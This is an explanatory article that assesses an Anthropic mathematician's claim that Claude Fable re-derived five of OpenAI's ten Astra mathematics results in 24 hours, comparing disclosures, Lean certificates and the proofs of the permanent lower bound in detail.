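# Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable solved five of OpenAI's ten Astra problems in 24 hours

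## OpenAI's ten results and the two models

On Saturday, 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released, had found the proofs. About a day later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude Fable had solved five of the ten problems within 24 hours. Anthropic was already selling access to Fable, so if the claim holds, any paying customer could use a model capable of a good part of what Astra had done.

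Astra and Fable are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then write text, including proofs. AI companies test such models on open problems, questions that no mathematician has yet answered, and in 2026 the models had several successes in quick succession. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. In July Alpöge used Fable to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, and OpenAI's ten results followed.

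### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, came with a 249-page paper of the same title. According to OpenAI, Astra produced the mathematical arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then rewrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. Another document, *How the Ideas Came Together*, describes how each proof developed.

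These are the ten, with OpenAI's own numbers. Alpöge's claim concerns numbers 4 to 8, which carry the mark (Fable).

1. Sphere packing: a lower ceiling on how densely equal balls can fill space in high dimensions.
2. Binary and spherical codes: a lower ceiling on how many codewords can coexist if any two must differ by a set amount.
3. Non-sofic groups: the first example of a group that finite permutations cannot approximate.
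4. Connes's rigidity conjecture (Fable): a disproof, by way of infinitely many different groups that share an algebraic "fingerprint" supposed to be unique to each.
5. Arithmetic circuit complexity (Fable): higher minimums for the number of arithmetic steps it takes to compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant.
6. Quantum parallel repetition (Fable): if two players who share quantum entanglement cannot always win a game, their chance of winning many copies at once falls exponentially.
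7. Closest vector problem (Fable): finding even a roughly nearest point of a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions, is as hard as 3SAT, a standard hard problem of computer science.
8. Ehrhart's volume conjecture (Fable): the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose center of mass is the only grid point in its interior.
9. Multicolor Ramsey numbers: a much faster growth rate for the size at which a colored network must contain a triangle of a single color.
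10. Compactness and degeneracy: disproofs of two conjectures about how many links a network can have while avoiding forbidden patterns.

The best known of these results, number 3, is not part of Alpöge's claim. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) gave it the most prominence. Astra constructed a group that is not sofic. A group is the mathematical description of a set of symmetries, and it is sofic if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can imitate its structure. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999. Before Astra's result, every group that anyone had examined was sofic, but nobody could prove that all groups are.

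Result 1 improves an upper bound on the density of sphere packings that had stood since 1978. In $d$ dimensions the density is at most about $2^{-\alpha d}$, and the new result raises $\alpha$ from 0.5991 to 0.6044. In 1,000 dimensions, ignoring lower-order terms, this lowers the bound by a factor of about 40. *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* also proves that the technique behind the bound, the Cohn–Elkies linear program, can never give a better exponent. Result 2 lowers the upper bounds for codes by exponential factors too. Result 9 concerns how large $N$ must be to guarantee a one-colored triangle when every link among $N$ points is given one of $k$ colors. The answer grows like $k$ raised to a power proportional to $k$, which is faster than $c^k$ for any constant $c$.

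Number 10 disproves two conjectures. Erdős and Miklós Simonovits conjectured that forbidding a finite family of patterns is, up to a constant factor, no more restrictive than forbidding some single member of it. Erdős also conjectured a limit on the number of links for patterns that one can dismantle by repeatedly removing a point with few links.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains the online catalog of Erdős's problems, called the release "big news" and ranked it above the May result, SiliconANGLE reported. Others were angry, and Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported their complaints. OpenAI says each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". That wording is more careful than the phrase readers quoted on the first day, "no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

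An AI model reconstructed the accounts in *How the Ideas Came Together* from the finished papers and the original chains of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The accounts include dead ends. On sphere packing, a long first attempt stalled at too weak a constant because it used inequalities that measure a function's overall size, which don't show where the function is negative. The successful proof used that information. In a blog entry that takes OpenAI's own title, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the software developer Willison (2026) called all this "a decent level of transparency" but asked to see the prompts as well.

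### The $2,000

A language model reads and writes text in chunks called tokens, and programmers who use it through its software interface, or API, pay by the token. OpenAI put "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions" at "roughly $2,000 at Sol API rates". Sol, or GPT-5.6 Sol, was the company's strongest public model that August. Astra had no price yet, so OpenAI valued its tokens at Sol's prices. Sol cost $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum about a later price cut. If Astra had only written tokens and read none, $2,000 would have paid for about 67 million of them, or just under 7 million per result. The figure measures how much text Astra needed, not what OpenAI spent to run the model.

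Readers disagreed about what the sum covered. SiliconANGLE and *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, in The Next Web, reported it as the total cost of all ten solutions. Willison took it as an upper limit for each solution, which would allow a total ten times as large. OpenAI's sentence supports the first reading because it refers to a "total" and uses the plural "solutions".

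Willison also spotted the bigger gap, that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many other problems it had spent similar sums on without solving them. Failed attempts accounted for most of the cost when the research institute Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of Astra on 68 open Erdős problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the model solved five of them in 14 successful attempts, which cost between $47 and $1,384 each, and that all attempts together cost over $220,000. Even at the top of the range that Epoch lists for each problem, the successful attempts total less than $5,400, under 3 percent of the overall cost. OpenAI may have picked its problems better or asked less of each attempt (Epoch required a finished Lean proof), so the ratio does not carry over to the ten results. Still, $2,000 probably understates the cost of getting ten theorems out of Astra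 by a large factor.

The $2,000 also excludes the training of Astra, the labor of OpenAI's staff, the writing of the papers, and the translation of the proofs into Lean, which can be a larger job than finding them. Epoch AI notes that the paper on May's Erdős result was 18 pages long and its Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog post by the technology company noze, reports that the data file in OpenAI's Lean repository records a running time of one week for the ten results.

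### What a Lean certificate guarantees

An ordinary proof is an argument in prose and formulas that other mathematicians read and judge, while a Lean certificate is a proof written as code. Lean breaks the code down into elementary logical steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks that they prove the theorem. If the check succeeds, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

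An author can cheat in Lean by writing "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unproved step through, or by declaring an extra axiom that assumes what the proof is supposed to show. noze found neither in OpenAI's ten main files, which rest on the three standard axioms of Lean's mathematical library. "Sorry" does occur elsewhere in the repository, in files for rechecking the proofs with a second program, Comparator. The organization that develops Lean built Comparator to withstand submissions that try to cheat.

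The ten main files contain correct proofs of the statements written in them, but the kernel cannot check whether those statements match the famous problems. For number 8, for example, the Lean file has to define convex body, volume, center of mass, and what it means for a grid point to lie in the interior. If one of those definitions were slightly off, the kernel would accept a proof of a different theorem without reporting an error. A person who knows the field therefore has to compare the formal statement with the problem. OpenAI made that easier than usual with a file that names the twelve main theorems, so a checker has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. On 1 August the same file listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents had done the checking up to then.

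A certificate also cannot show that a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that the company's GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions in published papers that Bloom had not known about. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE. Lean would still have accepted correct proofs of all ten. If a model proves a theorem the day after someone else has published a proof, Lean can confirm that the model's proof is correct but not whether the model had seen the earlier one.

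### Who could use Astra, Sol and Fable

OpenAI built Astra for long tasks on which several AI agents work together. In August 2026 it was "still awaiting public release", according to Quartz, and SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been demonstrating it to policymakers in Washington. OpenAI released it in September as GPT-6 Astra. Sol was available to any developer who paid the API prices.

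Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models, after Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that users worldwide would have access to Fable from the next day.

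From 20 July, the more expensive subscriptions, Max and Team Premium, included Fable for up to half of their usage limits, while Pro and Team Standard subscribers could pay for it with credits, according to a notice reproduced in Willison's *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026). Fable had been back on sale for a month by the time OpenAI published Astra's results. It is no longer the top model in its line, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents the second of its two successors.

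Earlier benchmark results suggested that Fable was strong at mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred hard, unpublished problems that Epoch AI runs with OpenAI's support. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level and Tier 4 as research-level. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points...* reports that in June Fable scored 87 percent on the first three tiers and 88 percent on a revised Tier 4, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75 percent. Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.5 had scored below 10 percent on that tier at the start of the year.

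Those scores are now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4. On 12 September, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Even in June, the benchmark measured something easier to arrange than a discovery, because whoever sets a FrontierMath problem already knows the answer.

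### Levent Alpöge and the Jacobian conjecture

Better evidence came from Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and Harvard. On 19 July, he had Fable working on the Jacobian conjecture, which the Chicago mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested to him. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes space around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space locally. The conjecture was that another polynomial map must then reverse it, so no two points land in the same place.

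Alpöge's post on X contained a map of three-dimensional space for which this fails:

$$
\begin{aligned}
F(x,y,z)=\big(&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The map has a Jacobian determinant of −2 at every point. But it has no inverse, because it sends $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ all to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$, which anyone can check by substitution.

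Others verified the result within hours, before Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, woke up the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, independently checked the map in Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. The two-dimensional case remains open. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London, who thought this was probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had so far played a significant role. It also reports that Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University considers a single counterexample a much smaller result than a proof of the conjecture would have been.

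Blumberg's distinction matters for the August claim. The Jacobian result shows that Fable could help produce new mathematics before Astra's proofs were public, when it could not have copied them. But that result is a three-line formula that a reader can test with pencil and paper, which is unusually convenient. Problems 5 to 8 each require a proof that covers infinitely many cases. Problem 4 is a disproof, like the Jacobian result, but showing that its groups have the required properties takes a long argument.

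## What was claimed and what Anthropic released

Alpöge made the claim in a short, informal thread on X. He wrote, "so after 24h i have half of them with fable". OpenAI had published on a Saturday and Alpöge mentioned the weekend, so the thread most likely dates from Sunday, 2 August. He described the run as "totally autonomous", with a "generic prompt", "no internet" and "paranoia to ensure no information leaked". After finding that X does not accept PDF files, he promised to link the proofs once they were "up on the cdn site". A CDN, or content delivery network, is a group of servers from which a company distributes its files. He identified the problems as numbers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on OpenAI's list.

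In the thread, Alpöge said he thought that Ehrhart's conjecture (problem 8) was the only one "so far" where both models had found "basically the exact same argument", which suggests that he expected more results. He did not say whether Fable had failed on the other five problems or was still working on them.

Commentators soon described the result in stronger terms. Gary Marcus, in *Two critical updates re*, called it a "fast partial replication" of OpenAI's work. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, wrote that Fable had "reproduced roughly half the results". "Replication" and "reproduced" could both mean that Fable found the same proofs as Astra, but by Alpöge's account it did so only for number 8. The others are better called re-derivations, meaning proofs of already announced results by someone who has not seen the first proofs.

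Marcus and Harvey also stressed that Fable was public, while Alpöge wrote only "fable". The model was on sale that weekend, so he probably did use the public one. But subscribers have usage limits, and an Anthropic employee like Alpöge may be able to run far more copies of the model for far longer.

### An employee's claim

Alpöge wrote in the first person, and the thread does not present the result as an announcement by Anthropic. The company had an obvious occasion to repeat the claim eight days later, on 10 August, when it published *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). That post is about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers that was then still open. The hypothesis places certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function on a single line. An unreleased research version of Claude had raised the proportion of these zeros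 that provably lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent.

The post names Alpöge as one of "Anthropic's own mathematicians" and credits him with helping to check the new result. A footnote refers back to the Jacobian conjecture. The post presents the zeta result as the latest example of how fast AI models are improving at mathematics. The five problems would have fit that theme well, but the post does not mention them. The evidence for the claim is therefore Alpöge's word and whatever proofs the runs produced.

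### What the four conditions rule out

"Totally autonomous" presumably means that nobody helped Fable with the mathematics once a run had started, for example by suggesting a lemma, pointing out a mistake, or saying which of two approaches looked better. A person still chose the problems, set up the system that ran the model, and decided which outputs counted as solutions.

The phrase also doesn't rule out non-mathematical help. In the Riemann work, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and from then on mostly sent messages like "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic reports that this seems to have helped Claude get over its initial doubt that it could make progress, and that a prompt with similar encouragement was used in the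 Jacobian work. Someone who sends a model back to work after 650 failures is deciding how persistent it will be, even without telling it how to prove anything. Alpöge did not say whether he restarted any of the Fable runs.

A "generic prompt" gives the same instructions for every problem. That rules out tailored hints, such as which groups to try against Connes's rigidity conjecture. However, Fable also needed a statement of each problem, which can reveal a lot. "Disprove this conjecture" is easier than "prove or disprove it", because the model doesn't have to try proving it. If the task is to improve a bound and the statement gives the exact bound that Astra reached, the model learns how far a good method should get. How strict the "generic prompt" condition was therefore depends on how Alpöge worded the prompt and the problem statements, and his thread contains neither.

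Fable had "no internet", so it could not look up OpenAI's paper, its Lean files, or the online discussion of them. It probably didn't learn the proofs in training either, because Anthropic had released it more than seven weeks before OpenAI published them. But Fable also couldn't search the literature, as Claude's helpers did in the Riemann work when they downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already made the same finding. It had to rely on what it remembered, so anyone who reads its proofs needs to check that the theorems it cites support the steps that use them.

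The last condition, "paranoia", is the vaguest. Information could have reached Fable through a copy of OpenAI's paper left in a folder, notes saved from an earlier session, or a problem statement written by someone who had already read the solution. Alpöge was evidently thinking about such leaks, but he did not list his precautions.

OpenAI had already picked the problems, an advantage that no precaution could have removed. Mathematics has thousands of open problems, and most of them are probably beyond any current model. OpenAI's announcement on 1 August showed that ten of them had proofs an AI model could find. Alpöge could go straight to those ten, even if Fable had no information about the announcement.

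Alpöge also did not report how many attempts Fable made at each problem, how many tokens it used, or how he decided that a proof was correct.

### The setup from May

Alpöge called the setup "similar" to the one behind his earlier announcement about the unit-distance problem, the Erdős conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in May. Anthropic employees soon reported that one of their own models, Claude Mythos, could do the same. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, they used a test system that they had built after AI solved another of Erdős's problems, number 1196. It ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting Claude work on a computer, where it can run commands and write and test its own programs. The system worked in three steps:

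1. Several copies of Claude Code received the problem. Each worked in isolation and developed its own ideas for a solution.
2. One copy summarized these ideas and passed the summary on.
3. Further copies, again working independently, continued from the summary.

Working separately in the first step helps because the copies are more likely to try different ideas. A group that shares its thoughts from the start may settle on the first plausible idea and get stuck if it fails. The summary then saves the second group from starting over. A copy of Claude writes it, so no person needs to read the partial results or choose among them. A system like this could fairly be called autonomous, although a person designed it.

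If the Fable runs followed the same pattern, "24 hours" is elapsed time, and many copies could have been working for most of it. In the Riemann project, which used a different model, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, copies of itself with separate assignments, for a day and a half. Anthropic says two developed the key ideas, 13 supplied those two with ideas, 30 tried to come up with something new and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the first version of the paper. Alpöge didn't say how large his teams were, but if they were anywhere near that size, solving five problems in a day would have taken hundreds of copies, or a smaller number working through the problems in turn.

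The May episode is also a useful precedent because more people commented on the quality of the result. Sholto Douglas, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote that Mythos had found a "cute, simple proof" and took this as a sign of "serious overhang", meaning results that existing models could already reach but that nobody had asked them for. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's. The Decoder reports that Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, although it apparently found OpenAI's solution as well. Anthropic then published a version of the proof prepared by another Claude model, Opus 4.7.

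### The papers on Anthropic's server

On 6 August, four days after the thread, Harvey repeated Alpöge's conditions but cited no proofs from the Fable runs. Harvey wrote that the claim still needed "an apples-to-apples public comparison".

Anthropic's file server now has four papers that fit the claim. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras* addresses problem 4 with a counterexample to Connes's conjecture. *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent* addresses problem 5, *Exponential parallel repetition for entangled games* addresses problem 6, and *The volume inequality in Ehrhart's conjecture* addresses problem 8. No paper on problem 7, the closest vector problem, has been found with them.

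| Problem | Paper | Result compared with OpenAI's | Date | Lean certificate | Prompt, logs, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Connes's conjecture | *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras* | Weaker: two groups instead of infinitely many | None found | None found | None found |
| 5. Permanent | *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent* | Same bound for formulas, nothing for circuits | None found | None found | None found |
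| 6. Quantum games | *Exponential parallel repetition for entangled games* | Same: exponential decay for every two-player game | None found | None found | None found |
| 7. Closest vector | None found | – | – | None found | None found |
| 8. Ehrhart's conjecture | *The volume inequality in Ehrhart's conjecture* | Same upper limit on the volume | None found | None found | None found |

For two of the problems, then, the papers contain less than Astra's results. On problem 4 the difference hardly affects the claim, because one pair of groups is enough to refute the conjecture. Unlike a single pair, Astra's infinite family also settles whether only finitely many groups can share the same algebra.

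The gap on problem 5 is more important. OpenAI announced new lower bounds for two ways of computing the permanent, circuits and formulas. A circuit can calculate an intermediate value once and use it many times, while a formula has to recalculate it for each use. The paper on Anthropic's server gives the same formula bound as OpenAI, of order $n^4/\log n$ for an $n\times n$ table of numbers, but no new bound for circuits. If this paper is all that Fable found, "solved problem 5" means that it proved one of the two bounds.

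#### Did Fable write them?

None of the four papers has an author, date or model name under its title. The main reason to connect them with the Fable runs is that Alpöge said he would put PDFs on the company's CDN, and papers with the right theorems are there.

Some details in the papers also fit Anthropic's account. The permanent paper mentions numerical experiments that the proof doesn't use, which a model in Claude Code could easily have run. The paper on quantum games depends on one large theorem by Mohammad Bavarian, Thomas Vidick and Henry Yuen. It takes more than a page to state exactly which form of the theorem it needs, and explains why the argument would still hold if the original were slightly different. A human author would normally look up the theorem and quote it, so the long explanation makes more sense if the author was working from memory, as Fable was without the internet.

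These details would fit other Claude models too. Anthropic had an unreleased research version of Claude by 10 August, and since the papers have no dates, they could come from a later run with a stronger model. They could also be polished versions of what Fable wrote, as with the proof that Opus 4.7 prepared in May. The four papers are still much more likely than not to come from the Fable runs, given Alpöge's promise and the match with his list. It is far less certain that they are word for word what Fable had produced after 24 hours.

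The wording of the permanent paper may also be a clue that the missing problem statement asked only for a lower bound better than $n^3$, the order of the older bound for formulas. The paper has "super-cubic" in its title, and its main theorem includes the statement that the formula size "in particular" grows faster than $n^3$. That would be an odd thing to emphasize if the assignment had been to reach $n^4/\log n$, since the weaker statement follows at once.

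Fable could have arrived at exactly the same expression as Astra without being told what to aim for. The paper's method splits the variables into blocks and adds up a contribution from each, and a closing remark shows that no choice of blocks can give more than order $n^4/\log n$. Two models that independently pushed this method to its limit would reach the same bound.

#### Checking without Lean

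OpenAI's Lean certificates already establish the theorems they state, so an error in one of Anthropic's papers would not undo the refutation of Connes's conjecture. It would mean that Fable had failed to prove a true result. This could well happen, because language models can write fluent arguments that have gaps. Without a Lean certificate, a specialist has to check the papers line by line. That is manageable for the paper on the permanent, which is ten pages long and proves most of what it uses. The quantum paper is harder to check because it relies heavily on the imported theorem.

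Problem 7 has neither a certificate nor a paper. For now, the only evidence that Fable solved it is its number in Alpöge's thread.

### How much OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI published far more about its proofs than Anthropic did about its own. It released the papers, the Lean certificates, the $2,000 estimate and accounts of how the ideas developed. OpenAI describes the accounts as a "readable, high-level narrative", so they can't replace logs.

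OpenAI was less open about how it had run Astra. Alpöge remarked that he "didn't see much discussion of prompting in the announcement". Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not disclose how many, so the gap that Willison had spotted remained. Marcus called this "a numerator without a denominator". Harvey added that OpenAI did not disclose how much guidance people gave the model.

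Alpöge's claim is easier to interpret on this one point. He did not choose the ten problems, so if he gave Fable all of them, it solved five out of ten in a day, whereas OpenAI solved ten out of an unknown number. Alpöge could still have made many more attempts at some problems than at others, which would make five out of ten less impressive.

Neither company published the prompts or complete logs, but Anthropic came much closer to doing so for the Riemann result. Along with the paper, it released Claude's explanation of how it reached the result, described Sumner's prompts, and counted the failed ideas. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper, and Claude worked with another employee to produce a Lean version that passes Comparator.

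Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote 31 million tokens over two sessions. At the Sol prices OpenAI used for Astra, those tokens would cost $930. A similar count for the Fable runs would show whether Fable needed about as much text as Astra, or a hundred times more, to solve these problems.

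## Problem 5: how hard it is to compute the permanent

The permanent is a number computed from a square table of numbers. Choose one cell from each row so that no two cells share a column, and multiply the chosen entries. Do this in every possible way and add up the products. For tables with two and three rows this gives

$$\operatorname{per}\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}=ad+bc,$$

$$\operatorname{per}\begin{pmatrix}a&b&c\\d&e&f\\g&h&i\end{pmatrix}=aei+afh+bdi+bfg+cdh+ceg.$$

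The determinant adds up the same products but puts a minus sign in front of half of them, so the first example becomes $ad-bc$. The signs make the determinant much easier to compute, because they allow shortcuts that the permanent seems to lack. The signs also make products cancel. If every entry of the 3×3 table is 1, the permanent is 6 and the determinant is 0. Both models' proofs depend on this difference.

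### Circuits, formulas and lower bounds

An arithmetic circuit is a list of steps, each of which adds, subtracts or multiplies two inputs or earlier results. Its size is the number of steps. A formula is a single written expression, and its size is its number of leaves, which are the variables and constants in it, counting repeats. Only circuits can reuse results, so a circuit can compute $x^8$ in three steps by repeated squaring, while a formula has to write $x$ eight times. The expression above for the 3×3 permanent has 18 leaves, and the equivalent formula $a(ei+fh)+b(di+fg)+c(dh+eg)$ has 15.

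A lower bound is a proof that no circuit or formula for a polynomial can be smaller than a certain size. Lower bounds for the permanent could help settle an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, which Leslie Valiant raised in 1979: whether two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, are different. VP contains the polynomials of moderate degree that small circuits can compute, where "small" means that the size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables. The permanent is among the hardest members of VNP because, as *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) explains, any polynomial in VNP can be turned into a permanent that is not much larger, except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. A proof that the permanent has no small circuits would therefore show that VP and VNP are different. The determinant does have small circuits, and according to *The Algebraic Cost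 of a Boolean Sum* (2025), the separation between the classes seems to lie in the differences between the permanent and the determinant.

Progress on this question has been slow. For an $n\times n$ table, the best lower bound was of order $n^2$ for circuits and $n^3$ for formulas. The circuit bound is nearly trivial, because a circuit has to use all $n^2$ entries. Kyriakos Kalorkoti proved the cubic bound for the determinant in 1985, and his method gives the same bound for the permanent if the formulas don't use division. The smallest known formulas have about $n^2 2^n$ leaves, far more than the cubic bound.

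### The proof in the Anthropic paper

*A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent* raises the lower bound on formula size from $n^3$ to order $n^4/\log n$. The paper is on Anthropic's file server and probably came from the Fable runs. It starts from Kalorkoti's method, which adapts an older idea of Eduard Nechiporuk. The method picks out a few variables and measures how much information the rest of the table must supply about them.

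In the 3×3 permanent, for example, pick $a$ and $e$ and sort the six products by which of the two they contain:

$$ae\cdot(i)+a\cdot(fh)+e\cdot(cg)+(bdi+bfg+cdh).$$

The four expressions in parentheses are the coefficients. They are algebraically independent, meaning no polynomial equation links them. $z$ and $z^2$ are not independent, since the second is the square of the first. The transcendence degree of a collection of polynomials is the largest number of independent ones in it, so it is 4 for the coefficients above and 1 for $z$ and $z^2$.

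By the transfer principle, a formula whose coefficients have a high transcendence degree must have many leaves. Suppose that $s$ leaves of a formula carry one of the chosen variables. On the way from such a leaf to the final result, each step that combines the value with an expression without chosen variables either adds that expression or multiplies by it. A stretch of such steps, however long, therefore turns a value $u$ into $Au+B$. The stretches end where two values that both depend on chosen variables meet. There are at most $s-1$ such meetings and $2s-1$ stretches. Each stretch has its own $A$ and $B$, so at most $4s-2$ quantities determine all the coefficients, and the transcendence degree is at most $4s-2$. The paper uses the slightly looser limit $4s+2$, so a formula whose coefficients have transcendence degree $\tau$ must contain at least $(\tau-2)/4$ leaves with chosen variables.

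Each leaf carries at most one variable, so the leaf counts of blocks that share no cells can be added. The classical proof uses the table's $n$ diagonals as its blocks, including those that wrap around the edge. Each diagonal forces about $n^2$ leaves, for a total of about $n^3$.

The Anthropic paper cuts every diagonal into arcs of $k=\lceil 2\log_2 n\rceil+4$ cells and shows that each short arc still forces about $n^2$ leaves. This is plausible because the cells of an arc lie in different rows and columns, so any subset of them can appear together in a product. The arc therefore has $2^k$ coefficients, which is more than $n^2$. For $n=4096$, an arc has 28 cells and about 268 million coefficients, while the table has about 17 million cells. Cutting the diagonals raises the number of blocks from 4,096 to 598,016.

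Many coefficients could still all depend on a few quantities. The paper rules this out with the Jacobian, a table of partial derivatives with one row for each coefficient and one column for each remaining variable. If some rows are linearly independent at even a single point, their coefficients are algebraically independent. The remaining task is to find a point where the derivatives are easy to compute.

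The order of rows and columns doesn't affect the permanent, so the arc can be moved to the top left corner. The paper then fills the table like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&\text{powers of }\omega\\ \text{powers of }\omega&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The top left block has $k$ rows and columns, and the bottom right block, which has $n-k$, consists entirely of ones. The other two blocks contain powers of $\omega$ and some zeros. Here $\omega$ is a root of unity, a complex number whose $M$-th power is 1, and $M$ is roughly between $n/2$ and $n$ apart from the few rows that the arc takes up. Now differentiate a coefficient with respect to the cell in row $s$ and column $t$ of the block of ones. Each derivative is a sum of a huge number of products, but the powers of $\omega$ make nearly all of it cancel. What remains is

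$$\gamma\,\omega^{tA+sB},$$

where $\gamma$ is a nonzero number and $A$ and $B$ depend on the coefficient. As $s$ and $t$ vary, this expression describes a wave with frequencies $A$ and $B$. Waves with different pairs of frequencies are linearly independent, a basic fact of Fourier analysis. The paper chooses the exponents in the table from powers of two, so that different coefficients get different pairs. For some coefficients the cancellation fails, but they make up at most a quarter of those it considers. At least $\tfrac{3}{256}n^2$ independent coefficients are left for each arc.

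For large $n$, each arc therefore forces at least $n^2/400$ leaves. There are at least $n^2/(2k)$ arcs, so the formula must have at least

$$\frac{n^2}{2k}\cdot\frac{n^2}{400}=\frac{n^4}{800k}$$

leaves. Since $k$ grows like $\log n$, this is of order $n^4/\log n$.

The argument fails for the determinant, as the paper notes, because a block of ones with two or more rows has determinant zero. The paper then mistakenly argues that because the determinant has formulas of quasipolynomial size, $n^{O(\log n)}$, a bound as strong as $n^4/\log n$ could not hold for it. A size of $n^{O(\log n)}$ can be far larger than $n^4$, so such formulas don't rule out the bound. The proof doesn't use this remark, but readers have to watch for such errors in a paper without a Lean certificate.

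### Astra's proof of the same bound

Astra's argument, in the fifth chapter of OpenAI's paper, is very similar. It also cuts the wrapped diagonals into pieces of about $2\log_2 n$ cells, uses the same transfer principle, and tests the Jacobian at a point with zeros in the top left corner and ones in the bottom right.

The main difference is in the other two blocks. Instead of powers of a root of unity, Astra uses powers of arbitrary distinct numbers, $p_1,p_2,\dots$ for the columns and $q_1,q_2,\dots$ for the rows. The derivative with respect to the cell in row $a$ and column $b$ then becomes

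$$L\cdot g_\alpha(p_b)\cdot h_\beta(q_a),$$

where $L$ is a nonzero number and $g_\alpha$ and $h_\beta$ are polynomials in one variable, of degrees $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Both degrees run from 0 to $n-k-1$. Polynomials of different degrees are linearly independent, and $n-k$ distinct points are enough to tell these apart. Astra therefore gets $(n-k)^2$ independent coefficients, one for each cell in the block of ones, and doesn't have to discard any.

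| | Anthropic paper | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cells per block | $\lceil 2\log_2 n\rceil+4$ | $2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ |
| Independent coefficients per block | at least $3n^2/256$ | at least $n^2/4$ |
| Minimum leaves without division | $n^4/(800k)$ | $n^4/(128\log_2 n)$ |
| Minimum leaves with division | not covered | $n^4/(192\log_2 n)$ |
| Minimum circuit size | not covered | $n^2(\log_2\log_2 n-3)/144$ |

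Astra's bound without division is more than 12 times as high, but both bounds have the same order of growth. The bigger difference in the formula result is that Astra also covers formulas with division. Such a formula can turn $u$ into $(Au+B)/(Cu+D)$, so each stretch involves more quantities, and Astra needed an extra argument to show that the coefficients still depend on few enough of them.

Alpöge thought Ehrhart's conjecture was the only problem on which the two models had found basically the same argument. But their proofs of the formula bound differ mainly in how they fill two blocks of a table. He may have counted that as a different argument, or compared Astra's proof with an earlier version of Fable's.

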